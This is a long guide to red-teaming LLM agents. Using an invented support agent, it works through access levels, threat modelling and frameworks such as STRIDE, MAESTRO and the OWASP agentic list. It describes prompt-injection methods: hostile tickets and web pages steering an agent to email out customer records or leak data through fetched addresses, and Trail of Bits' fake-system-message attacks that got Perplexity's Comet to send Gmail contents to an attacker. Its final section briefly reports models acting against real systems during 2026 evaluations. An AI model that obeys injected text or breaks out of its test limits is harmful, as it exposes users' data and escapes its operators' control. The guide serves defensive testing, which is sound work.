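# Phased red-team engagements for LLM agents: threat modelling, then black-box, gray-box and white-box testing

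## LLM agents as targets, and three levels of tester knowledge

Red teaming is the authorised practice of attacking a system as a real adversary would, so that its owners learn of its weaknesses first. The term comes from military war games, where a red team played the enemy and a blue team defended a position. Computer security adopted the term. According to the online summary *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, work on artificial intelligence then widened its meaning to cover harmful or biased outputs as well as break-ins.

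A large language model (LLM) produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent is an LLM that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results, in a loop that ordinary software runs. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as sending an email or querying a database. Some definitions are stricter. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, also requires that the agent plan its work and keep some memory of it. Tools matter most to a security tester because an agent that goes wrong may use them to take harmful actions, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger, while a chatbot can only produce harmful text.

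### One run of an agent

For example, an online shop might have a support agent that can look up orders, read customers' tickets and send emails. A customer writes that her parcel has not arrived. The software around the model first assembles the model's input from the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions (be polite, discuss only this customer's orders); the tool definitions, which give each tool's name, description and parameters; and the customer's message. The model then outputs a short piece of structured text containing the name of the order-lookup tool and an order number.

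Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The software reads the request, runs the lookup under the agent's own database account, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then runs again on the longer input. It may request another call, such as one to read the ticket the customer opened last week, or it may write its reply. In a simple agent, a reply without a tool call ends the run. The full record of messages, calls, arguments and results is called the trace.

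Shahriar and colleagues divide an agent's loop into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Few systems need all eight. Simple tool-calling agents skip planning and reflection, and only agents with a store of documents or memories to search use retrieval. Most of the published attacks in their survey target reasoning and action selection, the stages where the model decides what to do next. The survey also lists three components that persist outside the loop: memory, the interface to tools and, where several agents share the work, the channel between them. Memory deserves a tester's attention because text stored during one run can still affect another run days later.

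The damage from a bad decision depends on the authority the operator has given the agent. Two systems can use the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action before the software carries it out.

### How outside text becomes action

By the second or third step, the model's input contains the operator's instructions, the customer's words and any tool results in one sequence of text. Labels mark the source of each part, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. A programmer who queries a database can send the command and the data separately, so that the database doesn't run a malicious customer name as a command. A language model has no such separation, so a sentence in a support ticket can change what it writes next, as can a sentence in the system prompt.

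Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the user's own message tries to override the operator's instructions. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, the documentation of an open-source testing tool, describes how Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealer's customer-service chatbot to agree to sell him a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar by giving it a new objective in plain words. Promptfoo classifies the case as jailbreaking, its term for getting round a model's built-in safety rules, though the two categories overlap considerably in practice. The chatbot could only reply with text, but an agent with a tool for entering orders might have entered the sale.

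In indirect prompt injection, the attack is contained in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a ticket. An attacker could open a ticket at the invented shop whose text contains instructions for the agent. The attack takes effect when somebody else's request leads the agent to read that ticket. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* notes that the attacker is typically not the current user. OWASP is a non-profit body for software security, and its AI Exchange is a shared guide to attacks on AI systems and defences against them. According to the same guide, the untrusted text usually reaches agents through tool outputs, such as the extracted content of a user-supplied PDF. The likelihood of the attack then depends on whether the attacker can access that data and alter it unnoticed.

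The attack does harm only if four things happen: the text reaches the model's input, the model acts on it by requesting a call, the software carries out the call, and the agent's account has the permissions the call needs. Only the second depends on the model's behaviour. The others depend on ordinary engineering, which is why the OWASP AI Exchange warns that controls written only into a system prompt are not enforced against injection. A line in the shop's system prompt that forbids discussing other customers' orders makes the second step less likely, while a database account that cannot read those orders stops the attack at the fourth.

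Testing the model by itself therefore leaves many of an agent's potential weaknesses unexamined. Promptfoo lists indirect injection among the weaknesses that appear only when a model is part of a larger application. Shahriar and colleagues classed about half of the attacks in their survey as native to agents, and found that a base model's safety training does not reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy.

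### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

Security practitioners distinguish two kinds of authorised attack. A penetration test looks for flaws across a system. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes assessors who mimic real attacks to find ways around security features, and who mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one. In a red-team exercise, testers start from an attacker's goal, such as reading another customer's orders, and pursue it by whatever route is open. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, drew much the same distinction in a paper on offensive security, which THE Journal summarised in *Cloud Security Alliance Issues Recommendations on Using AI for 'Offensive Security'* (2024).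 It describes red teaming as simulating a complex, multi-stage attack by a determined adversary, often to see whether the defenders detect it and respond.

The difference affects what it means when a test finds problems or finds none. Covert testing is the closest thing to a red-team exercise that Scarfone and colleagues describe. They say it examines the damage an adversary could do, does not test every control, and normally exploits the most rudimentary vulnerabilities. A team that reaches its goal through the first weakness it finds has shown something important about that weakness, but may have learned nothing about the others.

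Work on agents often mixes red teaming with penetration testing, but the OWASP AI Exchange separates them. Its red-team exercises pursue an objective such as data theft or task hijacking over many sessions, while its penetration tests cover four layers (the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and messages between agents). Other sources use "red teaming" more loosely. *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, by Ajayi for the security company Hacken, describes a security audit with eleven groups of weaknesses to test. Promptfoo uses the term for running thousands of automated probes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang et al., 2025) arranges its tests under twelve threat categories, which suits broad coverage more than the pursuit of one goal. An engagement (one agreed, time-limited piece of red-team work on a named system) can reasonably include both, provided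 the client knows which one produced each finding.

### What the tester knows

Testers also differ in how much they know about the target, and the usual terms for this come from software testing. NIST's glossary entry *White Box Testing* defines the term as testing an application's internal structures or workings as opposed to its functionality, and gives "clear box" and "glass box" as synonyms. Scarfone and colleagues apply the terms to security, using "white-box" for techniques that analyse an application's source code directly and "black-box" for techniques that work on the compiled program without knowledge of the source.

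The 2008 guide uses "gray-box testing" for a test that combines both kinds of technique. Most people now use the term for testing by someone who has part of the inside knowledge. The closest equivalent in the guide is the insider scenario, in which testers start behind the firewall with the access and network information that an ordinary employee would usually have. The guide also calls overt testing "white hat" and covert testing "black hat". Those terms refer to whether the organisation's IT staff know about the test and have nothing to do with source code.

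The meanings of these terms vary even more for agents, because people disagree about what the box is. In machine-learning papers, it is usually the model. Shahriar and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to query the system and observe its outputs, gray-box access as partial knowledge, such as the system prompt or tool definitions, and white-box access as including the model's weights or gradients. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does. Gradients measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output, and an attacker who can compute them can search automatically for effective attack strings. Promptfoo also treats the model as the box. It defines white-box testing as having access to the model's architecture, training data and weights, and black-box testing as seeing only inputs and outputs. It defines no gray-box level.

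Application security puts the boundary around the whole application, and the model is often a component rented from another company. Ajayi defines black-box testing as testing through exposed user or programming interfaces without access to the internal design. Gray-box testing adds architecture, test identities, logs, selected configuration and limited source access. White-box testing adds source code, prompts, policies, model and tool configuration, data-flow details and the means to observe the system as it runs, but Ajayi's definition does not include model weights.

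The same test can get a different label under each definition. Suppose a tester has all of the invented shop agent's code, and the agent calls a commercial model over the internet. Ajayi would class the test as white-box. Under the survey's definition it is gray-box at most, because the tester doesn't have the model's weights, and under Promptfoo's definition the model is still a black box. A tester who has only the system prompt has gray-box access according to the survey, but Ajayi lists prompts under white-box.

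Advice can mislead in the same way. Promptfoo recommends black-box testing to most developers because they lack access to model internals. That is a sound reason to skip gradient-based attacks, but developers can still read the agent's source code, which they wrote. The survey's finding that most attacks succeed black-box also depends on its definition of the term. The finding is good evidence that attackers can often succeed without weights or internal documents. But it describes published attacks, and failed attacks are seldom published, so it does not show what share of a particular agent's flaws an outsider would find.

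How much attackers know about an agent is also separate from what they can do to it. Shahriar and colleagues note that attackers may be able to do more than access the model, such as write to the agent's memory, publish content that it will retrieve, or control a tool that it invokes. Someone who knows nothing about an agent can still put text into its input by posting a web page that it later reads. A black-box test that uses only the chat window therefore leaves out part of what outsiders can do.

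In what follows the box is the agent as its operator built it, and the three terms have the meanings in this table.

| What the tester holds | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside user's access, and the channels where outsiders can place content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt and tool definitions | No, unless the agent leaks them | Some or all | Yes |
| Architecture documents, logs and traces | No | Some or all | Yes |
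| The agent's source code and full configuration | No | No | Yes |
| Model weights | No | No | Only where the text says so |

The gray-box column is stricter than Ajayi's definition, which allows some source code. Limiting all code reading to the white-box level makes it easier to tell afterwards which findings needed the code.

### The Cloud Security Alliance guide and the four phases

*Agent Red Teaming* (2026), a web page by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, attributes the three access levels to the Cloud Security Alliance's guide and puts both source code and model weights under white-box. The attribution is doubtful, because the guide's contents list follows its twelve threat categories and has no chapter on access levels. One passage, on manipulating an agent's goals, comes close by recommending that testers of multi-agent systems try scenarios with full and with partial visibility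 of the system. The consultancy's page also presents threat modelling as part of the Alliance's framework, but Huang puts it out of scope and refers readers to a separate framework, MAESTRO. Ajayi is the safer source for the three levels.

The guide's four phases are the stages of running any test, whatever the tester knows, so a team could go through all four in a black-box test and again in a gray-box one. The summary *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* lists them as preparation, execution, analysis and reporting, and Snyk Labs, the research group of a software-security company, lists the same four. The Tech Jacks Solutions page has five phases, which it describes as the consultancy's own arrangement.

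No published standard appears to prescribe threat modelling, then black-box, gray-box and white-box testing in that order, though separate sources support parts of the sequence. The OWASP AI Exchange calls for a threat model before any agent testing, and Scarfone and colleagues say that external testing usually precedes internal testing when a client wants both. Ajayi describes the three levels as options to choose from before testing begins, and does not suggest that a team should work through them in turn.

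The engagement starts with threat modelling, in which the team writes down what the agent can reach, who might attack it, and the worst that could happen if an attacker controlled its actions. In black-box testing, the team attacks with only the access and knowledge of an outside user or of someone whose content the agent reads. In gray-box testing, it attacks again using inside material such as the system prompt, tool definitions, architecture documents or logs. In white-box testing, it reads the agent's source code and configuration, both to explain the attacks that worked and to find flaws the attacks missed.

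## Threat modelling: assets, entry points and worst-case compromise

A threat model records what the agent can reach, who might attack it, where they could get in, where trusted and less trusted parts of the system meet, and the worst that could happen. Testers use it to choose what to attack first and, later, to judge whether a strange result matters. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, complain that developers put agents into production before anyone has modelled the threats to them. They base this on conversations with security teams, not on a survey.

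### The shop-support agent

For this threat model, the invented online shop has a support agent with five tools. The agent can read tickets, fetch web pages (such as a courier's tracking page), look up orders by customer number, send email and issue refunds. Its system prompt contains a rule against discussing other customers' orders and a $200 limit on refunds. The lookup tool uses a single database credential that can read every customer's orders. Anyone, customer or not, can file a ticket. No staff member approves the agent's actions beforehand, and the agent keeps no memory between runs.

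### What the agent can reach, and who can write to it

Threat modelling begins with an inventory of the agent's tools, data, credentials and memory. Microsoft advises teams to consider assets before attacks, and its list of assets includes users' trust in the system's output, the integrity of prompts and the integrity of the agent's actions. For each tool, the team notes which arguments it accepts, whose authority it uses, what it can change and whether anyone can undo the change. Reversibility deserves its own column because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* lists deliberate limits on high-impact or irreversible actions among the signs that a threat-modelling effort has worked.

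Credentials need separate entries because a tool's description can understate what the tool can access. The shop's lookup tool accepts one customer number at a time, but an agent that runs in a loop can call it again with the next number. The credential behind the tool gives access to every order, so its inventory entry should be "all orders".

Rules in the system prompt do not narrow that entry, because a prompt injection may override them. The inventory therefore lists the $200 limit as an instruction to the model. The refund software may also enforce a limit, but that is unknown until someone reads the code.

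Memory is easy to overlook in an agent that officially has none. The shop's agent keeps nothing between runs, but the ticket system stores text that a stranger filed on Monday and includes it in the model's input on Thursday. Agents with long-term memory carry more risk. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), slides by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and still influenced its answers weeks later.

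Next, the team lists every channel whose content an outsider can write, ideally field by field. In a ticket, for example, the attacker chooses the subject line and sender's name as well as the body. According to AgentWiki's *Lethal Trifecta*, which relies on an account by the software developer Simon Willison, an attacker compromised the coding tool Cline through the title of a public GitHub issue. A bot that sorted incoming issues read the title, and the attacker went on to steal publishing credentials and release a malicious software package.

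Data from inside the organisation can also contain text written by outsiders. If the shop's checkout form has a box for delivery notes, the agent will read what customers typed there when it looks up orders in the shop's own database. Business partners' systems are entry points too. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, gives an example in which an airline's booking service sends a travel-booking agent data containing an instruction to skip the approval step.

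### Trust boundaries, attackers and the worst outcome

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company, puts one wherever security controls govern, or should govern, a connection between components, and groups components that share boundaries into trust zones.

The words "or ought to" matter for agents because a diagram of existing controls alone would leave out the boundary that an attacker is most likely to cross. That boundary lies between the text of a ticket and the operator's instructions, where there should be a control but only the model's training separates the two. The shop's software and its order database already have a control between them, the database credential, although it grants far too much access.

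The team then names the attackers and matches them to connections. Trail of Bits calls each attacker-connection pair a "threat actor path" and works through the pairs to avoid missing a way to gain privileges or expose data. For the shop, one pair is a stranger and the ticket form, and another is a web page's owner and the page-fetching tool. A customer, unlike a stranger without an order, can write delivery notes. An employee may be able to edit the system prompt, and the supplier of a software library could alter the loop that runs the agent.

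The list of threat actors can include people and companies that are not criminal. Bishop Fox includes an honest employee whose date format leads a travel-booking agent to book the wrong flight, and an airline that moves costs from the ticket price into fees so that its fares look cheapest to the software. It also reports that some organisations begin by treating their own agent as an insider threat.

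The worst-case compromise is the most harm an attacker could do with full control of the agent, limited only by its current permissions. Assuming full control lets the team set aside, for now, how easily the model could be fooled and ask only what a hostile employee could do with these five tools and this credential. At the shop, that employee would look up one customer number after another and email the results to an outside address.

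The outcome has to be something a tester can observe. "The agent leaks data" is too vague, since two people could look at the same trace and disagree about whether it happened. They would have little reason to disagree about "A mailbox outside the shop receives the order records of all customers." *Agentic Red Teaming* (Fogel, 2026), an article from the security vendor Pillar Security, makes a similar distinction between findings. An engineer can't act on a report that an agent responded to an adversarial prompt, but a report that an attacker can read other customers' orders through the support agent identifies the data and the people affected.

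Testers can show that the path exists by getting one invented customer's record sent to a mailbox they own, without stealing every record. Whether the path extends to all records depends on ordinary limits, such as a cap on tool calls per run, and the team should write those down as questions too.

### Combinations of tools

A review that approves tools one at a time would pass all three of the shop agent's tools, because each looks acceptable by itself. An agent that could only read tickets might be misled but could not act on the attacker's instructions. An agent that could only look up orders could not send the records outside the shop. One that could only send email could send a stranger a rude or convincingly fraudulent message, but no order history. The theft requires a ticket to bring in the attacker's instructions, a lookup to obtain the records and an email to send them out.

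In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, treat an agent's overall risk as a combination of the risks of its parts, including how one risk can worsen another. They argue that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's standard method for rating the severity of software flaws, is no longer sufficient for agents, because a flaw that looks minor, such as untrusted data entering through a tool, can lead to serious harm to a user elsewhere in the system.

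Fogel gives an example similar to the invented shop. Someone who questions a customer-support agent may learn that it can query an order database. Inspecting the agent's connections shows that its account can read every row, and that it can also post to an internal Slack channel when it escalates a ticket. Another agent watches that channel for commands to deploy software. A question about an order could therefore trigger a deployment, and questioning the support agent would never reveal that route. The example is hypothetical and comes from a company that sells this kind of discovery, but the reasoning applies to any set of connected tools.

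Five tools make ten pairs, a sixth adds five more, and the number of longer sequences grows even faster, so nobody can examine every combination in a large system by hand. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), a follow-up on keeping threat models current, describes a way to limit the work by tracking connections between trust zones rather than between individual components. For the shop, this means looking first at the tools that bring in outside text and the tools that send anything out, and then at what lies between them.

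### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quick test for the risk of data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported this kind of attack since April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

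One integration can supply all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models. An agent using the server could read public issues that an attacker had filed, access private repositories and publish a proposed code change containing what it found in them.

The shop's agent meets the test because it has order records, strangers' tickets and an email tool. Teaching slides from UT Austin point out that the task often requires one of the conditions, so the operator has to remove another. A support agent has to read tickets, so the shop can either narrow the agent's access to orders or close the routes by which data can leave. Removing the email tool isn't enough to close them, because fetching a web page sends the page's address to an outside server, and that address can contain stolen data. The page-fetching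 tool therefore goes into the threat model twice, as an entry point and as an exit.

The test covers only data theft, so used alone it would leave gaps in the shop's threat model, such as a ticket that persuades the agent to grant an undeserved refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such attacks by widening the third condition to include changing state, which means altering something outside the conversation, such as a payment record. Under the rule, an agent should meet no more than two of the three conditions within a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison agreed that his test had missed these attacks and that Meta's version includes them.

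Even the wider rule gives only yes-or-no answers, which don't show how large the harm could be. Suppose the shop replaced its credential with one that opened only the orders of the customer whose ticket the agent was handling. The agent would still have private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. But the worst case would shrink from the entire customer base to one customer at a time, which is probably the biggest improvement the shop could make.

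The test also does little to set priorities among agents. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar observes that the agents enterprises already use often meet all three conditions. A company with twenty such agents would learn that all twenty deserve attention, but not which to examine first.

Meta's rule applies within one session, so it can miss attacks that carry over into later ones. If an agent summarises a hostile ticket into a customer's file, a later session may read that file as internal material. A careful team therefore treats anything an agent wrote after reading outside text as outside text too. Meta acknowledges that its rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its replies, and that a user who confirms every warning without reading it defeats the supervision.

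### STRIDE, MAESTRO and the OWASP list applied to one agent

Threat-modelling frameworks work best as a check on an inventory the team has already made. The three below start from different questions, and applying each to the shop's agent shows how they differ.

STRIDE is the oldest of these frameworks. According to Bishop Fox, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst goes through a diagram of the system and asks whether each threat could occur at each point. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) divides the system into layers instead. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, describes seven: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure,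 evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The analyst looks for threats within each layer, then across layers, and rates them by likelihood and impact.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists ten risks, coded ASI01 to ASI10, but does not set out a procedure. OWASP (2025) compiled it with more than 100 contributors and published it in December 2025.

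| Threat to the invented shop agent | STRIDE | MAESTRO | OWASP agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket text redirects the agent | Tampering, if the analyst thinks of it | Layer 7, agent goal manipulation | ASI01, agent goal hijack |
| One credential reads all orders | Information disclosure, elevation of privilege | Layer 4 or layer 6 | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse |
| The agent emails order records to an outsider | Information disclosure | Layer 2, data exfiltration, and layer 7, agent tool misuse | ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation |
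| Staff cannot trace a refund to the ticket that caused it | Repudiation | Layer 7, repudiation | No category of its own |
| A flood of tickets stops the service | Denial of service | Several layers | No category of its own |
| Stored traces expose customers' data | Information disclosure, if the diagram includes the trace store | Layer 5, data leakage through observability | No category of its own |
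| Customers trust a fraudulent email from the shop's real address | Spoofing, loosely | Layer 7, agent tool misuse, loosely | ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation |

STRIDE works well on the parts of the shop that resemble ordinary software. It leads an analyst to the excessive credential and to the question of whether the shop's records connect a refund to the ticket behind it. It is weakest on the ticket itself, because a conventional diagram shows a ticket as data flowing into a process, and none of the six categories prompts the analyst to ask whether that data could determine the next action. Huang considers STRIDE too narrow for agents and says it needs AI-specific additions. Bishop Fox attributes the problem to STRIDE's fixed roles, since an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once.

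Bishop Fox's worked examples suggest that STRIDE is enough when an ordinary program in the agent's place would face much the same threats. In one example, the agent only retrieves approved vendors and travel profiles from an internal database, so STRIDE suits that system. STRIDE is not enough for the shop, because its agent might send an email if a ticket contained a request for one, which an ordinary program that displayed tickets would never do.

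MAESTRO covers places that a team focused on prompt injection may forget. The best example at the shop is the observability layer. Traces record tool results, so the trace store gradually fills with order records and becomes worth stealing. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, used the seven layers to look for weaknesses in a prototype network-monitoring agent, so the framework is usable outside large multi-agent systems. It does require a lot of sifting, because Huang's lists include threats such as rigged marketplace ratings and manipulated pricing models, which are irrelevant to a single support agent.

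Similar threats can also be placed under different layers. Bishop Fox, for example, puts an over-privileged booking agent under layer 6 and excessive database permissions under layer 4. This does no harm as long as the team records the threat somewhere. A bigger risk is that a team lists the threats for each of the seven layers and skips the cross-layer step. The theft of the shop's orders starts with stored tickets, passes through the model and the software that runs its tools, relies on a credential in the infrastructure and ends at a mail server, so only the cross-layer step shows the whole attack. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, expands the seven layers to ten in three domains and adds cross-cutting layers for matters such as identity and monitoring.

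The OWASP list identifies the shop's central weakness fastest. ASI01 covers outsiders planting new goals in text that an agent reads. Sotiropoulos illustrates it with an email that makes Microsoft's Copilot send a user's earlier messages to an attacker when the user asks for a summary. ASI09 also leads a team to consider what customers might do if they received a fraudulent message from the shop's genuine address, which Willison's test would not. But several entries hardly apply, because the shop's agent doesn't run code it has written or communicate with other agents. The list also has no step for naming attackers or drawing boundaries. The shop's worst case combines ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03, so a team that tested each entry separately might never try the full sequence.

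For a single agent like this one, it is reasonable to trace the paths first, then check for agent-specific attacks with the OWASP list, and then use STRIDE to cover repudiation and denial of service. MAESTRO is worth the extra effort when several teams own different layers or when agents work together. Bishop Fox also recommends combining frameworks, and judges a threat model by whether it improves the system's security. None of these sources measures which framework finds more real flaws.

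### The finished threat model and the ranked hypotheses

The table below gives the invented agent's threat model. It includes open questions because Trail of Bits treats unwritten assumptions as something to uncover and document, and an unchecked assumption is often a good place to attack.

| Element | Shop-support agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Tools | Read tickets, fetch web pages, look up orders by customer number, send email, issue refunds |
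| Data | All customers' order records, all tickets, traces of earlier runs |
| Credentials | One database credential that reads every order; access to the mail and refund services |
| Memory | None between runs, though stored tickets can reach later runs |
| Content that outsiders can write | Ticket bodies, subject lines and sender names; web pages; delivery notes inside order records |
| Ways out | Email; the addresses of fetched web pages |
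| Trust boundaries | Public to ticket system; web to page-fetching tool; outside text to operator's instructions, with no enforced control; model's requests to the software that runs tools; that software to the order database |
| Attackers | Stranger with a ticket, customer, owner of a web page, employee, supplier of a software library |
| Worst-case compromise | A mailbox outside the shop receives the order records of all customers |
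| Other feared outcomes | Refunds above $200 or to the wrong person; fraudulent email from the shop's real address |
| Open questions | Does the refund software enforce the $200 limit? Does anything cap lookups or emails in one run? Which addresses does the mail tool accept? |

The last step turns this into attack hypotheses that a test could confirm or refute. Huang's procedure ranks threats by likelihood and impact. But before testing, nobody knows how often the model will follow a planted instruction, so a numerical likelihood would be a guess. The team can more safely rank threats by how much harm the outcome would do, how little access the attacker needs, and whether any known control other than the model's own behaviour could stop the attack.

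| Rank | Hypothesis | Reason for the rank | Where testing starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ticket can make the agent email other customers' orders to an outsider | Affects every customer, and anyone can file a ticket | Black-box |
| 2 | The same records can leave in the address of a fetched web page | Same harm, and it survives a restriction on email | Black-box |
| 3 | A ticket can obtain a refund above $200 | Direct loss, and the only known limit is in the system prompt | Black-box, then the refund code |
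| 4 | Text on a web page can redirect the agent | Same outcomes, but the agent must first fetch the page | Black-box |
| 5 | A delivery note can redirect the agent | The attacker must place an order and guess that the agent reads the note | Gray-box |
| 6 | The agent can send fraudulent email from the shop's address | Harms customers without exposing any records by itself | Black-box |

The order is a judgement, and another team might well put refunds first at a shop that sells expensive goods. It should also change as evidence comes in. If the mail tool turns out to accept only customers' registered addresses, the second hypothesis moves to the top.

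Writing the threat model requires inside knowledge that an outside attacker would not have. If the people who wrote it also run the black-box tests, they will find it hard to act as if they didn't know about the single credential. One remedy is to tell the black-box testers only the feared outcomes and the public entry points, and to hold back the rest until the gray-box phase.

### The audit of Perplexity's Comet browser

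*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published by Trail of Bits in February 2026, describes this procedure applied to a real product. Perplexity, an AI search company, hired Trail of Bits to attack Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, before its launch. The tests took place in April 2025. The assistant can read the current page and the user's browsing history, and can operate the browser much as a person would.

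The threat model had two main trust zones. The user's machine held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers hosted the chat and agent sessions. The testers then treated the assistant's tools for fetching web addresses, controlling the browser and searching its history as data paths between the zones. If a user is logged in to Gmail, for example, an assistant that controls the browser can open the mailbox without a password. The testers therefore concluded that a hostile page might use the tools to steal private data from logged-in sessions or to act in the user's name.

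They then built five demonstration attacks from four injection techniques. One technique placed directions for summarising a page in the page itself, and the assistant often followed them when the user asked for a summary. Another presented the attacker's request as a security measure, such as a check that the visitor is human. The other two used text formatted to look like either system instructions or a message from the user. The techniques were often more effective in combination. In all five attacks, the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the contents of the user's Gmail to the attacker's server. In four of them, a link on the attacker's site redirected the browser to Gmail, so the assistant treated private mail as part of the page.

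The threat model gave the testers a definite outcome to aim for by mapping a route that connected a public web page to a logged-in mailbox and an outside server. It could not have supplied the wording of the attacks, because only experiments can show which details matter. One attack depended on spelling mistakes that the testers had made by accident in a fake system warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it.

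It is harder to tell how much the threat model helped. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credits the systematic approach with finding gaps before launch and says the framework now informs the company's own testing. But no second team tested without a threat model for comparison, and the company that sells the method wrote the account. The account omits the number of attempts, the attacks that failed and the time spent. Fake system messages and fake user requests are general-purpose tricks that an experienced tester would probably try on any assistant. Willison's three questions, which he published two months after the tests, would also have shown within minutes that Comet was open to data theft. The fuller threat model also identified attacks that act in the user's name, but every published exploit steals email. To measure the benefit, a client would have to give two comparable teams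 the same agent and the same number of days, but give only one team a threat model.

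## Preparing the test environment and counting successes

The worst case in the threat model is the theft of every customer's order records. Testers who try to cause it need written permission and an environment where success harms nobody. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) puts two steps before writing risk scenarios or planning attacks: preparing the environment, and confirming whom the testers will alert when something goes wrong. For an agent, it makes more sense to write the threat model first, because it shows which tools need harmless substitutes.

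### The written agreement

Practitioners call this agreement the rules of engagement. It begins with written authorisation from someone with authority over the system, stating who may attack it and between which dates. Without that document, a tester's actions may be indistinguishable from a crime. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four allied authorities advise software vendors to assure good-faith researchers that anti-hacking laws permit their work. The advice concerns outsiders who report flaws, but hired testers need the same assurance.

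A client can authorise attacks only on what it controls. The invented shop can't give permission to attack the company that hosts its model or the courier whose tracking pages the agent reads. Testers need either those companies' consent or copies of their systems to test against.

SC Media's column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists the usual terms of a penetration test: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials, the conditions for stopping, a duty to notify the client if testers come across production data, and rules for keeping and destroying evidence. Tests of agents need a few more terms. OpenAI (2026) reviewed its arrangements with outside evaluators after the incidents described below, and the review covered requests for internet access, requests to lower a model's safeguards, and the monitoring of runs.

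The guidance from CISA and its partners favours the widest possible scope, because arbitrary limits constrain researchers but not attackers. If the shop excluded its ticket form to spare the support staff, testers could not test the most serious hypothesis in its threat model. Instead, the shop can let them attack every entry point in a copy of the system and very few in the live one.

The stop procedure lists the people who can halt the test and the events that require them to do so. For the shop, those events might include a real customer's record appearing in a trace, a message sent outside the test network, or a logging failure. Stopping the test means ending the agent's running processes and revoking its credentials, since any process still running could keep using them. The team should rehearse this before the first attack.

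### A copy of the shop that testers can damage

The table shows one way to build a test copy of the invented shop.

| Part of the shop | In the test copy | What the testers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and orders | Invented people, with a unique marker string in each record | Proof of which record leaked |
| Accounts | Two customers and one stranger without an order | A way to show that one person can reach another's data |
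| Email tool | Same interface and checks, but delivery only to test mailboxes | A sent message that no real person receives |
| Refund tool | Same interface and checks, but entries go to a test ledger | A completed refund that moves no money |
| Web access | A gateway that allows listed test pages and blocks everything else | A record of every address the agent requested |
| Traces | Complete, and stored where no agent can alter them | Evidence that survives the run |
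| Tickets, orders and ledger | A saved snapshot, restored before each attempt | Attempts that all start from the same state |

The substitutes for email and refunds must behave like the real tools. If the real refund service rejects anything above $200 but the substitute accepts larger refunds, the test can produce a false finding. If the substitute is stricter than the real service, the test can miss a real flaw. Changing a tool's description can also alter the model's choices. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 50 simulated services, including versions of Gmail, PayPal and Slack, whose tools keep the names, descriptions, input formats and return formats of the originals. Every action in them is reversible, and testers can reset a service to any saved state.

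Testers need a record made outside the agent to get complete traces. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERA, a framework for testing agents in which a gateway between the agent and its tools logs every call. The gateway records both the tool's true result and the result the agent received, which differ when testers plant an attack in between. VERA also saves the steps that create the starting data as a script and replays them exactly for each run.

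If the testers don't restore the snapshot between attempts, the shop's agent might read the first attempt's hostile ticket during the second attempt, and the testers would attribute the first ticket's effect to the second.

Some controls, such as the mail provider's filters, may exist only in the live system. If an attack works in the copy, the team can repeat it once against the live agent, using its own accounts and an invented customer's record, provided the agreement allows it.

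### Containment failures in the summer of 2026

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had acted against real systems on the internet during cyber capability evaluations, in which evaluators gave a model a hacking task. None of these was a red-team test of a product, where testers attack an agent that has an ordinary job.

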